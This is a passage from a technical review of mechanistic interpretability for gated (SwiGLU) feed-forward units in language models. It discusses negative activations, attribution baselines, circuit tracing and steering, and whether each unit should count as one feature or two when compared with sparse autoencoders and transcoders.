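These experiments show that models use negative gate inputs, but they don't show that the negative pole of a SwiGLU unit has a meaning, because the clamp acts on the gate input g and not on the activation a.

Clamping g removes small activations of both signs, but it doesn't affect the large negative activations that make up the negative pole, because they come from an open gate.

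In unit 31.9634, for instance, the clamp would remove the activations on "once" contexts, which are positive under GLUScope's convention. It would not change the activations on "meanwhile" contexts, which are the unit's strongest negative ones.

The difference is easy to overlook because Kong and colleagues also studied Pythia, whose units have no second factor, so the clamp removes exactly the negative activations. Their most detailed example is unit 5,176 in the second layer of Pythia 1.4B, which separates function words such as "for" and "the". Often both words give the unit a negative input. GELU reduces the strongly negative input to almost zero but not the mildly negative one, so later layers can still distinguish the two words.

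In Llama too, both words in such a pair can have negative gate inputs, but the most strongly separated pairs usually have one positive and one negative gate input. Kong and colleagues treat their layer-by-layer comparison of these pairs as only suggestive, because clamping negative inputs automatically affects pairs with two negative inputs the most.

Testing the negative pole would require setting a to zero only when g is positive and u is negative. Repeating this for each of the other three sign combinations would show how much of a unit's effect comes from each. The same benchmarks and controls would work, but the controls would also have to match the size of the removed activations, which differs greatly between combinations.

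### Is SiLU effectively a ReLU?

Many researchers have ignored negative gate inputs because they regard SiLU and GELU as smooth versions of ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze quote *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which calls GELU "essentially the same activation as a ReLU" and welcomes case studies of mechanisms that use its negative values. They offer unit 31.9634 as such a case, the first to their knowledge. With a ReLU in place of SiLU, this unit could not promote *again* after "once", because a negative gate input would give an activation of exactly zero.

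Their example shows a plausible mechanism, and experiments by Kong and colleagues show that removing negative gate inputs can seriously damage a trained model. ReLU is therefore a poor approximation of SiLU for at least some units in the models they tested.

Whether a model needs the negative values at all is less clear. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained small models with 51 million parameters from scratch, some with SiLU's negative side and some without. After a billion tokens, the loss was 3.441 with the negative side and 3.439 without it. They warn that, with two runs per design, they could not have detected a difference below about 0.01, which is roughly SwiGLU's advantage over ReGLU in Shazeer's experiments.

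They also removed the negative side gradually from two pretrained models while continuing to train them. Compared with the same training without the removal, loss was 0.165 higher for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.341 higher for Llama-3.2-1B, making perplexity 18% and 41% higher. By then the models had trained for another 118 million tokens with the negative side completely gone, and the gap for Qwen was still narrowing. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the negative side from every layer of ten pretrained models without further training, the models broke down, but so did models that lost a similar amount of activity from open gates.

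Together, these results suggest that a model relies on the negative values because it was trained with them. A model trained without them might do almost as well, at least at small sizes. Someone choosing an activation function could therefore reasonably treat SiLU and ReLU as close substitutes, but this doesn't mean that the negative values in an existing SwiGLU model have no effect.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan also found a use of negative gate inputs that doesn't depend on what any single unit means. In most middle-layer units of the gated models, w_out points at least slightly in the same direction as w_in. When g is slightly negative, such a unit reduces the stream's component along w_in, whether that component is positive or negative. If it is positive, u is positive and the activation is negative, so the unit subtracts some of the w_in direction. If it is negative, u is negative and the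 activation is positive, so the unit adds some of that direction back.

Each unit contributes little, but a layer has thousands of them. On average, the next gated layer reduces the component along a direction in the residual stream by 15% to 46%, and most of this reduction comes from units with negative gate inputs. A layer reduces the previous layer's output at the same token no more than that layer's output at a different token, so the reduction is not specific to particular content.

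This general shrinking does not explain the grammar results. Clamping the bottom 40% of units in Llama should disrupt the shrinking far more than clamping the top 1%, yet only the top 1% affected grammar. The shrinking also does not describe unit 31.9634, whose w_out points away from its w_in, so that with a negative gate input it strengthens what it detects. But because of the shrinking, many small activations may have no separate meaning for a tool to describe. In a unit that only contributes to the shrinking, small positive and small negative activations have the same effect.

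## How should a negative activation be read in circuit tracing and steering?

A unit with a negative activation may contribute to the model's answer or counteract it, and the sign of the activation alone is not enough to tell which. The difference matters in circuit tracing, the search for the small set of components that led to a particular output, and when researchers steer a model through such components.

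### Activation, gradient and attribution

Suppose a unit has an activation of −4 on some prompt, and a researcher wants to know how it affects a target token's logit. The gradient is the rate at which the logit changes with the activation. If the gradient is −0.5, raising the activation by 1 lowers the logit by 0.5. The unit's attribution is the activation times the gradient, (−4) × (−0.5) = 2, so the unit adds 2 to the logit.

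If the response is linear, setting the activation to zero removes these 2 points, and doubling it to −8 adds 2 more. Changing it to +4 makes the unit subtract 2 instead of adding 2, which lowers the logit by 4. The table compares the four possible pairs of signs.

| Activation | Gradient | Attribution | Change if set to zero | Change if doubled | Change if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | −2 | +2 | −4 |
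| −4 | −0.5 | 2 | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −2 | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| −4 | 0.5 | −2 | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The first two units support the target equally and the other two inhibit it, although each pair has one positive and one negative activation.

Attribution also doesn't depend on the arbitrary sign and scale of a unit's weights. If w_in and w_out are reversed or rescaled so that the unit's output stays the same, the activation and the gradient both change, but their product, the attribution, does not. Doubling the activation also has the same effect in all these equivalent versions of the unit, while the effect of setting it to +4 depends on the version.

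The gradient can differ between prompts. Part of it comes from the fixed angle between w_out and the target's unembedding vector, but the rest passes through later layers, whose response depends on the prompt. The target usually changes with the prompt too. A unit with the same activation on two prompts can therefore support the answer to one and inhibit the answer to the other.

### Compared with what?

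Activation times gradient measures the unit's effect compared with an activation of zero. With another baseline b, the attribution for an activation a is (a − b) times the gradient, so the choice of b can change the attribution's sign.

For example, suppose a unit's mean activation is −3, its activation on this prompt is −1, and the gradient is −0.5. With zero as the baseline, the unit adds 0.5 to the target's logit. With the mean as the baseline, its attribution is (−1 + 3) × (−0.5) = −1. Both are correct, because the unit supports the target but less than usual.

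The same thing can happen with a ReLU unit, but zero is clearly that unit's inactive state and its lowest possible value. In a SwiGLU unit, zero lies between the two poles. If the unit reaches both poles about equally often, its mean is close to zero and the two baselines nearly agree. They differ more when a unit reaches one pole more often, as with unit 31.9634 in OLMo-7B, which subtracts a little of *again* on most tokens. Setting this unit to zero makes *again* more likely than usual, while setting it to its mean preserves the usual subtraction.

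A third baseline is the unit's activation on a slightly different prompt. If a unit has an activation of −4 after "The parents" and 4 after "The parent", the difference is −8, twice as large as the difference from a baseline of zero. If the activation is −4 after both, the difference is zero and the method attributes nothing to the unit, even if it contributes a lot to both predictions.

### Hidden units as the parts of a circuit

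Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) used all three baselines in their study of circuits made of hidden units. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts to find a circuit and another 40 pairs to test it.

They ranked the units by attribution to the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, and kept the highest-ranking ones. A unit counts separately at each token position. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its mean activation and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's units to their means. If the circuit is good, nearly all of the difference remains in the first test and very little in the second.

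The researchers analysed the activations a, just before the output projection. Earlier circuit studies had mostly used the coordinates of the layer's output, after the projection. Each hidden unit writes to all of these coordinates at once, so its effect is spread over thousands of numbers. Circuits built from hidden units were about 100 times smaller at similar quality. About 100 units were enough to control the verb form, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests with a better attribution method. Circuits built from hidden units in Gemma-2-2B, a GEGLU model, were also about 100 times smaller.

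Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden units work well because the activation function acts on each one separately, which encourages the model to put distinct information in individual units. They did not test this explanation directly, but they found that the attributions of hidden units vary more and include more extreme values, so a few units can account for a large share of the effect.

They also repeated the search without paired prompts, which is closer to ordinary use because researchers often have no suitable contrasting prompt. Here they calculated attributions against zero but still set units to their mean in the main test. Because these baselines differ, a unit with an activation of −3 on every prompt can have a large attribution even though replacing it with its mean changes nothing. The overall result was the same when they set the units to zero instead, so the small size of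 the circuits does not depend on this choice, although the ranking of an individual unit still can.

In their case studies, Arora and colleagues excluded 12 units by hand because they appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. Seven of the 12 still appear in the results for a task in which the model infers a user's gender. On prompts about male and female users, each had an average attribution of about 4% to 14%, apparently of the total score that the researchers were tracing. Five of the seven were active at their negative pole. Using each unit's mean as the baseline would probably have given the seven units much smaller attributions, since they are always active.

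### Tracing through a SwiGLU layer

The first attribution method in the study was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between the baseline and the actual activation. With 10 steps, it needed 10 backward passes through the model. The better method, RelP, needs only one. It treats some nonlinear parts of the model as constants when calculating gradients. This does not change the model's predictions, and Arora and colleagues tested all circuits on the original model.

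For a SwiGLU unit, RelP treats the σ(g) in SiLU(g) = g · σ(g) as a constant, s. The activation becomes s · g · u, a product of two linear functions of the input. Multiplying the gradient of this product by the input gives 2 · s · g · u, twice the activation, because the gate and the value each receive credit for the whole product. RelP halves the gradient at this point because every path through a SwiGLU layer would otherwise count double.

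In the earlier example, g = 3, u = −4 and the activation is −11.43. The components that produced g and those that produced u each get half of the credit, −5.72. A component that supplied all of g and none of u would therefore have an attribution of −5.72 to this unit. The negative sign means that the component made the activation more negative, which may have helped the target.

To extend this attribution to the output, Arora and colleagues divide the component's attribution by the unit's activation and multiply by the unit's own attribution. In the example, the component accounts for half of the activation (−5.72 of −11.43), so if the unit adds 2 to the target, 1 of those 2 points came through the component. The division removes the sign of the activation, which they point out need not match the sign of the unit's attribution.

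Treating σ(g) as a constant works better for open gates than for closed ones. At g = 3, the constant is 0.95 and the true slope of SiLU is 1.09. At g = −3, the constant is 0.05 but the true slope is −0.09, so RelP has the wrong sign for the effect of a small change in the gate input. The error matters little at the two poles, where the gate is open, but it is a reason to be cautious about small activations that come from negative gate inputs.

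*RelP* (2025) compares the method with activation patching, which replaces an activation and measures the change in output. Across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, RelP matched the measured effects more closely than ordinary gradient attribution. The improvement was largest for the residual stream and for the outputs of whole feed-forward layers, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about individual hidden units.

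### Negative activations that support the answer

Arora and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for units whose attribution depended on the last digit of the sum. Their results include all four pairs of signs, and the table shows one example of each, with its average attribution as a percentage.

| Unit (layer.number) | Activation | Last digit of the sum | Average attribution |
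|---|---|---|---|
| 22.12637 | positive | 0 | 1.33% |
| 28.11237 | negative | 2 | 3.67% |
| 30.8574 | positive | 7 | −1.37% |
| 31.5580 | negative | 2 | −1.77% |

Their full list for the last digit has 48 entries, and in 29 of them the unit's activation is negative. The average attribution is positive in 21 of these 29 entries, negative in seven, and rounds to zero in one. The largest attribution in the list, 3.67%, also comes from a negative activation. These proportions may not hold for other units, because some units appear more than once and all were selected because their attribution predicted the digit well. Still, reading negative activations as inhibition would be wrong for most of the negative entries in this list.

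Two units on the list show why the gradient matters. Unit 31.9428 has a positive activation and a positive attribution when the sum ends in 5. Both are negative when the sum ends in 6, so its gradient is positive in each case. Unit 28.10436 has a negative activation when the sum ends in 7 and a positive one when the sum ends in 6. Its average attribution is positive both times, so its gradient must usually have opposite signs on the two kinds of prompt.

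This is possible because the target in these experiments is the sum of the five highest logits, and the five tokens depend on the prompt. A unit with a positive attribution raises this sum but does not necessarily support the correct answer. A unit that raised all five logits equally would have a high attribution without changing which of the five tokens was most likely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports only the total in these lists, but its follow-up, *ADAG*, calculates a separate contribution to each token.

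### How the method selects and labels negative units

Selection depends on attribution, so a negatively active unit can enter a circuit as easily as a positively active one. The paper is less clear about units that inhibit the output. Its formula keeps a unit only if its attribution is at least 0.5% of the summed logits, which would exclude every unit with a negative attribution. But the lists of results include many such units, with average attributions as low as −5.46%. The paper may apply the cutoff to the absolute value, but it does not state this. The instructions for Arora and Wu's code library for this work, *TransluceAI/circuits*, give the same cutoff of 0.005 and do not mention the sign either.

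The paper labels units with the descriptions that Choi and colleagues wrote for each pole. It puts a plus or minus after each unit's number, as in "L23/N8079-", but never defines these marks. They almost certainly refer to the two poles, because the list for one type of agreement sentence has a plus entry and a minus entry for each unit, each with its own description. The list gives only one attribution per unit and does not indicate which pole was active. This is reasonable for paired prompts, because the attribution depends on the difference between two activations and the unit may be at a different pole on each prompt.

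In the other case studies, the paper shows one pole's description per entry. The pole's sign appears to match the sign of the unit's activation on the prompt, but neither the paper nor the library's instructions state how the software chooses between the two descriptions. The word "positive" is also ambiguous. Arora and colleagues write that unit 21.9178 promotes odd sums "when positive", but they list its negative pole as supporting sums that end in 9. They may be using "positive" to describe the attribution rather than the activation.

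The wrong pole's description can be badly misleading. The negative pole of unit 28.10436 supports sums ending in 7, and its description is about years such as 2017. The positive pole's description is about days of the week. Neither description mentions addition, but the negative pole's contains the right digit.

*ADAG* avoids part of this problem by describing groups of units from their behaviour on the prompts under study. It groups units that respond to similar input tokens and have similar effects on the output. Units with similar inputs often had opposite effects, and a group that mixed them would be hard to steer because changes to its units would cancel each other. With 64 groups, the chosen method put almost no pairs with similar inputs but opposite effects together, while such pairs made up 10% to 23% of within-group pairs in three simpler methods. The model that describes output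 effects receives scores from −10 to 10, so it can distinguish promotion from suppression.

The input attribution formula in *ADAG* may separate units that support the same answer. If the word "Dallas" drives one unit to 4 and another to −4, the formula gives "Dallas" a positive attribution for the first unit and a negative one for the second. The units would look like opposites and end up in different groups, even if both supported the answer "Austin". Since the sign of an activation is arbitrary, the grouping would depend on chance. Dividing each attribution by the unit's activation would solve this. The accompanying text describes the attribution as a proportion of the activation, but the formula does not include the division.

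### Steering the state-capital circuit

In the main case study by Arora and colleagues, the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, it has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their method found 257 units with high attributions for this question. The 23 they picked by hand form six groups, which they named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Every group except "say Austin" contains at least one unit that was active at its negative pole.

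To steer a group of units, they multiplied each unit's activation by the same number, α. Setting α = 0 turns the units off, and α = 2 doubles each activation, whatever its sign, so positive and negative units can be steered together. Adding 5 to every activation would instead have strengthened the positive units and weakened or reversed the negative ones.

They chose one value of α between −4 and 4 for each group. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the new answers fitted the groups' names. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. A negative α reverses the sign of a unit's activation, so not all of these experiments simply test removal.

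Their experiment rescaled the single unit 23.8079 by multipliers from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, which could change the answer from the capital to the state. Every multiplier above zero kept the unit's activation negative, so the result depends on the strength of the negative activation and not on what the unit does when its activation is positive.

*ADAG* repeats the analysis with automatically formed groups and sets their activations to zero. On the Dallas question, the model originally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without a group labelled "capital city first token", it answers "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Without a group labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1%. Removing a third group raises "Austin" to 98.4%, which more than doubles its odds against all other tokens. *ADAG* calls this group inhibitory because of its effect on the output,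 which is the correct criterion for signed units.

### Using signed units in practice

When labelling a unit in a circuit, a researcher should use the description for the sign of its activation on that prompt, as the tool by Patel and colleagues already does. The size of the activation is also worth comparing with those of the exemplars behind the description. If the exemplars have activations near −6 and the unit's activation on the prompt is −0.3, the description may not apply, because a slightly negative gate input could have caused the small value.

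For steering, multiplying the observed activation is safer than setting it to a fixed number. Multipliers between 0 and 1 weaken the unit's existing contribution, and multipliers above 1 strengthen it. Large multipliers can push the unit far beyond the values it reaches on real text, where gradient-based predictions are no longer reliable.

Negative multipliers require more care. A multiplier of −1 changes an activation from −4 to 4, which reverses what the unit writes to the residual stream, but the rest of the model still processes the original prompt. Inputs at the unit's positive pole are not the reverse of those at its negative pole, so the result may not resemble what happens when the unit is naturally positive. The positive pole may also have an unrelated meaning, or none. If the reversal lowers the logit of "Austin", the new answer depends on which other tokens were already likely.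 It could be another capital or "Texas", neither of which is the opposite of "Austin".

Researchers could test a suspected contrast by transferring a unit's activation from one real prompt to another. In another experiment by Arora and colleagues, Llama had to give the opposite of a word in nine languages. Unit 22.9062 had a positive activation for "big" and a negative one for "small", and supported the output in both cases. A researcher could insert the unit's activation from a "small" prompt into a "big" prompt in the same language. If the unit carries the contrast, the model should shift towards the answer for "small". The unit's average attribution is below 1% for both words, so the shift may be visible only in the logits.

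## Should a unit with two poles count as one feature or two?

A SwiGLU unit should usually count as two features in comparisons with sparse autoencoders and similar dictionaries. Features in those dictionaries normally have no negative activations, so each can match only one of the unit's poles. Counting the unit as one feature makes more sense for studying its output, because both poles use the same output vector.

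Counting each pole separately can change whether a layer or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) appears to have more candidate meanings. A feed-forward layer in Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 units, while a common SAE for the model has 16,384 features and so seems to offer many more candidates. If each pole counts as a feature, the layer has 18,432 candidates, more than the SAE.

The choice also affects the percentages that studies report. Suppose that out of 100 units, 30 have two readable poles, 50 have one and 20 have none. Then 80% of the units have at least one readable pole, 30% have two, and 55% of the 200 poles are readable. Examining only positive activations would also give a figure of about 55%, because which pole is positive is random, but it would miss about half of the 110 readable poles.

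### Three ways to represent the activation

A researcher can keep the signed activation a, split it into max(a, 0) and max(−a, 0), or take its absolute value. The table applies these options to four units on a single token.

| Unit | Signed | Positive part | Negative part | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

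Splitting preserves all the information, because subtracting the negative part from the positive part gives the original activation. It raises the number of features from four to eight, but four values are non-zero either way, so the usual measure of sparsity, the number of non-zero values per token (L0), stays the same. The share of active features falls from 100% to 50%, which makes the layer look sparser although the layer itself hasn't changed.

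Taking the absolute value keeps the number of features at four but discards the sign of each contribution. Unit B subtracts 8 times its output vector, but an absolute value of 8 could also mean that it adds 8 times that vector. Absolute values are useful for ranking units by strength, but they cannot replace the activations in a model of the layer.

Ranking matters because SwiGLU activations are almost never exactly zero. To make a layer sparse, researchers keep the k strongest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. With k = 2, ranking by signed value keeps A and C, while ranking by absolute value or by the split values keeps A and B. If the four output vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, the squared length of the layer's output is 81 + 64 + 16 + 9 = 170. The signed ranking keeps 57% of this and the other two keep 85%.

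The three representations also need different interpretability scores. As the invented food unit showed, a description can score well on absolute values while ignoring the difference between the poles. A signed unit needs a two-sided description, such as "food, positive for the past tense and negative for the future tense", and a simulator that can predict negative numbers. A split unit gets two ordinary descriptions, each with its own score, so a clear pole does not score lower because the other pole is hard to interpret.

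### A benchmark that ranks by signed value

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares the hidden units of five models with learned features. The features came from SAEs trained on the outputs of feed-forward layers and, for two of the models, also from transcoders. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder, the direction it detects in the input, and a decoder, the vector it adds to the output. The decoder corresponds to a unit's output vector, w_out.

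Most of the tests came from SAEBench, a collection of automatic benchmarks for SAEs:

- Explained variance measures how much of the original vector the features can rebuild.
- Absorption measures how far a simple concept, such as words starting with S, spreads over several features. Lower is better.
- Sparse probing measures how well a few features predict a property of a text, such as its sentiment.
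- Automatic interpretation has a language model describe a feature and then predict from the description which other texts activate it.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether one can remove an unwanted association, such as gender in a classifier of professions.

The table shows the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. The last row is a model with random weights.

| Source of features | Explained variance | Absorption | Sparse probing | Automatic interpretation | SCR |
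|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.699 | 0.087 | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.170 |
| Transcoder | 0.637 | 0.025 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.104 |
| All units | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.041 |
| Top 10 units per token | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.045 |
| Random model | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.798 | 0.679 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that learned features have only a limited advantage. In Llama-3.1-8B, automatic interpretation scores were similar, at 0.817 for the SAE and 0.807 for the top 10 units. But the random model scores 0.68 on this test in Gemma and beats the top 10 units on sparse probing, so small differences on these two tests are weak evidence of how meaningful a model's features are.

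One of the researchers also read the top ten texts for 50 features from each source without knowing the source. They found a pattern in 14 of the units, 18 of the units under top-10 selection, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. Many of the transcoder patterns were superficial, such as a particular word.

The top-k rule keeps the "k largest activations", and its formula contains no absolute value, so as written it would choose an activation of 4 over one of −8. The study also counts a feature as alive only if it is above zero at least once, and represents it with texts on which it is above zero. Favoring positive values loses little in GPT-2 and Pythia, which have ungated units, but it leaves out the negative poles in Gemma and Llama.

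Omitting the negative activations probably does not bias the average readability of a pole, because the sign is arbitrary, but it means that the scores cover only half of the layer's poles. The explained variance of 1.000 for all units requires activations of both signs. Discarding the negative ones may also partly account for why the top 10 units explain so little variance, although 10 units out of 9,216 would be very few in any case.

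Sign also affects how Ye and colleagues match units to transcoder features. They find 527 pairs whose output vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9, which include 5.7% of the units and 3.2% of the features. Since they search for the highest signed cosine, a feature that copied a negative pole perfectly would not count as a match. Its decoder would point along −w_out and have a cosine of −1 with the unit's output vector.

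Because the sign of a gated unit is arbitrary, transcoder features should match −w_out about as often as w_out. Searching for both would raise the share of matched features to about 6.4%. The share of matched units would be between 5.7% and 11.4%, depending on how often the same unit has a match at both poles. Most features would still have no close match in this layer.

### Matching transcoder features to poles

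Shabalin and Piotrowski counted the two poles separately throughout their comparison with transcoders. On each token, they kept the strongest 32 to 128 of a layer's split activations. When they also trained a linear map to correct the output of these sparse layers, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original predictions than they did with transcoders. The transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately, which suggests that some of what they reconstruct has little effect on the predictions.

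A transcoder feature that copies a unit's positive pole should have its encoder along w_gate + w_in and its decoder along w_out. For the negative pole, the encoder should point along w_gate − w_in and the decoder along −w_out, so that a positive feature activation has the same effect as a negative unit activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both match the same unit with cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7.

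The table shows the share of such features for some of the 13 transcoders. The first two columns of results use a threshold of 0.6 in a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The last column uses 0.7 and averages over the second half of the layers.

| Model and transcoder | Share of all features | Share of active features | Share of active features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, sparser version | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
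| Gemma 3 4B, sparser version | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrower version | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

On average, neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features, so they make up a much larger share of active features than of the dictionary. The claim that they account for over half of the activity in late layers depends on the threshold and on which layers are included. When the share is averaged over the second half of the layers, the claim holds for seven of the 13 transcoders.

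These shares are much higher than the 3.2% that Ye and colleagues found, but sign is only one of the differences between the measurements. They also use a stricter threshold of 0.9, study a layer in the middle of the model, and count each feature once regardless of how often it is active.

Each matching transcoder feature corresponds to a single pole of a unit. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, most matched units have only a few matching features, with a median of two, which Shabalin and Piotrowski describe as one for each sign, plus an occasional second copy. Unit 4,858 in layer 20 is an example. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped the text of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and measured how unit and feature activity varied with position in the line. One transcoder feature follows the unit's positive pole and another follows its negative pole, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.94. Both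 poles are sensitive to position in the line, but the transcoder represents them with two features.

One of the study's counts, the share of units with at least one match in the transcoder, does not distinguish the poles. The matching test uses the absolute cosine between output vectors, so a unit counts as matched even if the transcoder copies only one of its poles. The share rose from 78% to 93% as the transcoder's width grew from 32,000 to 256,000 features, and it did not rise further at a million.

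Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, to see which features both would learn. With a million features each, the two transcoders shared about 22,000. They compare this with the 20,480 poles of the layer's 10,240 units. The similarity is weak evidence that the layer has one stable feature per pole, because fewer than half of the shared features match a unit. With a different training method and 262,000 features, the transcoders shared about 67,000, but only about 13,000 features matched a unit.

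Single poles do well in some tests of interpretability. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 received ten excerpts for each of two features and classified another excerpt as belonging to one of them. It did about as well with poles as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with poles when they came from the whole range of activations.

On 113 classification tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, the best single pole beat the best transcoder feature on 79, lost on 15 and tied on 19. However, transcoders were much better at detecting specific two-word phrases, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the right phrase for 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, compared with 0% for the selected poles. Splitting units by sign therefore does not produce the very specific features that a large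 dictionary can learn.

### Dictionaries whose features can be negative

An alternative to splitting the units is to let learned features have both signs. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary SAEs waste features by representing opposites separately. An ordinary SAE needs two features with opposite decoders to represent "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", while a signed SAE can use the positive and negative activations of one feature.

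Their SAE measures how far the input points along each feature's direction, then applies a gate with two thresholds. The feature's activation is positive above the upper threshold, negative below the lower one, and exactly zero between them. A separate calculation sets the size of the activation, so that the pressure towards sparsity does not shrink active values. If a share p of all features come in opposite pairs, a dictionary that would otherwise need H features needs only H(1 − p/2), or half as many when p = 1.

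On artificial data built from signed directions, this works as intended. A signed SAE with 128 features had almost the same reconstruction error as an ordinary gated SAE with 256 (both about 0.00996), while an ordinary gated SAE with 128 had an error of 0.0130.

Wieciech and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They compared a signed SAE with 16,384 features to an ordinary gated SAE with 32,768, both at about 64 active features per token. On feed-forward outputs, the signed SAE explained 1.6 percentage points more variance in Pythia and 2.2 more in SmolLM3. It explained 0.8 and 0.7 points less on attention outputs, and almost the same amount on the residual stream.

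The share of features that were never active also fell, from 73.7% in the ordinary SAE to 0.2% in the signed one on Pythia's feed-forward outputs, and by 82 percentage points in SmolLM3. This makes the half-width result less impressive, because the ordinary SAE for Pythia had only about 8,600 features in use, compared with about 16,350 in the signed one. An ordinary SAE with 16,384 features also used about 8,600, so doubling its width had added almost no working features. The experiment shows that the signed design uses a larger share of its features, but not that one signed feature replaced two unsigned ones.

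A more direct measure is the share of signed features that were active at both signs. Wieciech and colleagues counted a feature if at least 32 tokens activated it measurably at each sign. The ranges below cover the full-width and half-width versions.

| Source of activations | SmolLM3-3B | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward output | 71–77% | 28–30% |
| Attention output | 16–32% | 8–14% |
| Residual stream | 4–8% | 44–48% |

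SmolLM3 is the only model in which most features on feed-forward outputs carry signal at both signs, although they summarise the result as if it held generally. In each model, the share of such features is higher for feed-forward outputs than for attention outputs. If the two signs are required to be more evenly balanced, the share is 28–29% for SmolLM3's feed-forward outputs and 5–6% for Pythia's.

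The pattern reverses among the strongest features. Of the 64 features with the largest activations, 12 on Pythia's attention outputs had positive and negative peaks within a factor of three of each other, while at most one did on the feed-forward outputs of either model. The dictionary's design also affects how many features are active at both signs. In an SAE that keeps the largest absolute values, nearly all features on feed-forward outputs were.

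### What signed features can suggest about signed units

These results concern features learned from a layer's combined output, not the layer's hidden units. A signed SAE feature detects and writes the same direction, so the inputs that make it positive and negative point in opposite directions. A SwiGLU unit also writes opposite outputs when its activation is positive and negative, but its strongest positive and negative inputs are at right angles. A high share of two-signed SAE features therefore cannot show that the two poles of a unit respond to related text.

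The results suggest that a layer's output often uses the same direction with both signs. Gated units could be one cause, since SmolLM3 has them, Pythia does not, and the share is higher in SmolLM3. But the models also differ in size and training data, and two models are too few to isolate the effect.

A feature can also be active at both signs without having two opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues present a two-signed feature from SmolLM3's feed-forward output that is positive at the end of clauses in explanatory prose and negative in the middle of dialogue or inner monologue. This contrast may be real, but it is much less obvious than the one between high and low pressure. Wieciech and colleagues did not run an interpretability benchmark, so their figures measure how efficiently the SAE uses its features, not how easily people can understand them.

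### The case for each count

The best argument for counting a unit as one feature is that its poles are not independent. A unit has one activation per token, so its two poles can never be active together, while two SAE features can. The 18,432 poles of a Gemma-2-2B layer can therefore be active in fewer combinations than 18,432 separate features could. If the unit encodes a signed contrast, splitting it also hides that both poles measure the same thing.

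The argument for counting two features is based on the unit's inputs. Transcoders learn a separate feature for each pole, but this is partly because their features are never negative, so a single feature cannot represent both. A transcoder with signed features would be a fairer test, and the geometry suggests that combining the poles would still be difficult.

Suppose w_gate and w_in are orthogonal unit vectors and all inputs have length 1. A signed feature with its encoder along w_in would have the correct sign at both poles, with values of 0.71 and −0.71. But it would reach 1 on an input exactly along w_in, where the gate input is zero and the unit is inactive. Any threshold low enough to keep the poles would also admit this input. Two features with encoders along the two pole directions could exclude it with a threshold between 0.71 and 1, since each reaches 1 at its own pole and at most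 0.71 on inputs along w_in.

Whether to count a unit as one feature or two should therefore depend on the purpose. Counting it as two is better for writing descriptions, choosing exemplars and comparing units to non-negative features. For such comparisons, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend treating positive and negative activations as distinct units of meaning. Counting it as one is better when tallying parameters or output directions. If a study reports both counts, readers can check whether its conclusion depends on the choice.

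Even two may be too few for some units. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the examples that activate a unit often form several coherent groups when weaker ones are included. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three units in layer 22 that each respond to several unrelated things. The corresponding transcoder features combine two to four units and isolate the colour more cleanly. Splitting such a unit by sign separates its two effects on the residual stream, but each half can still mix several meanings.
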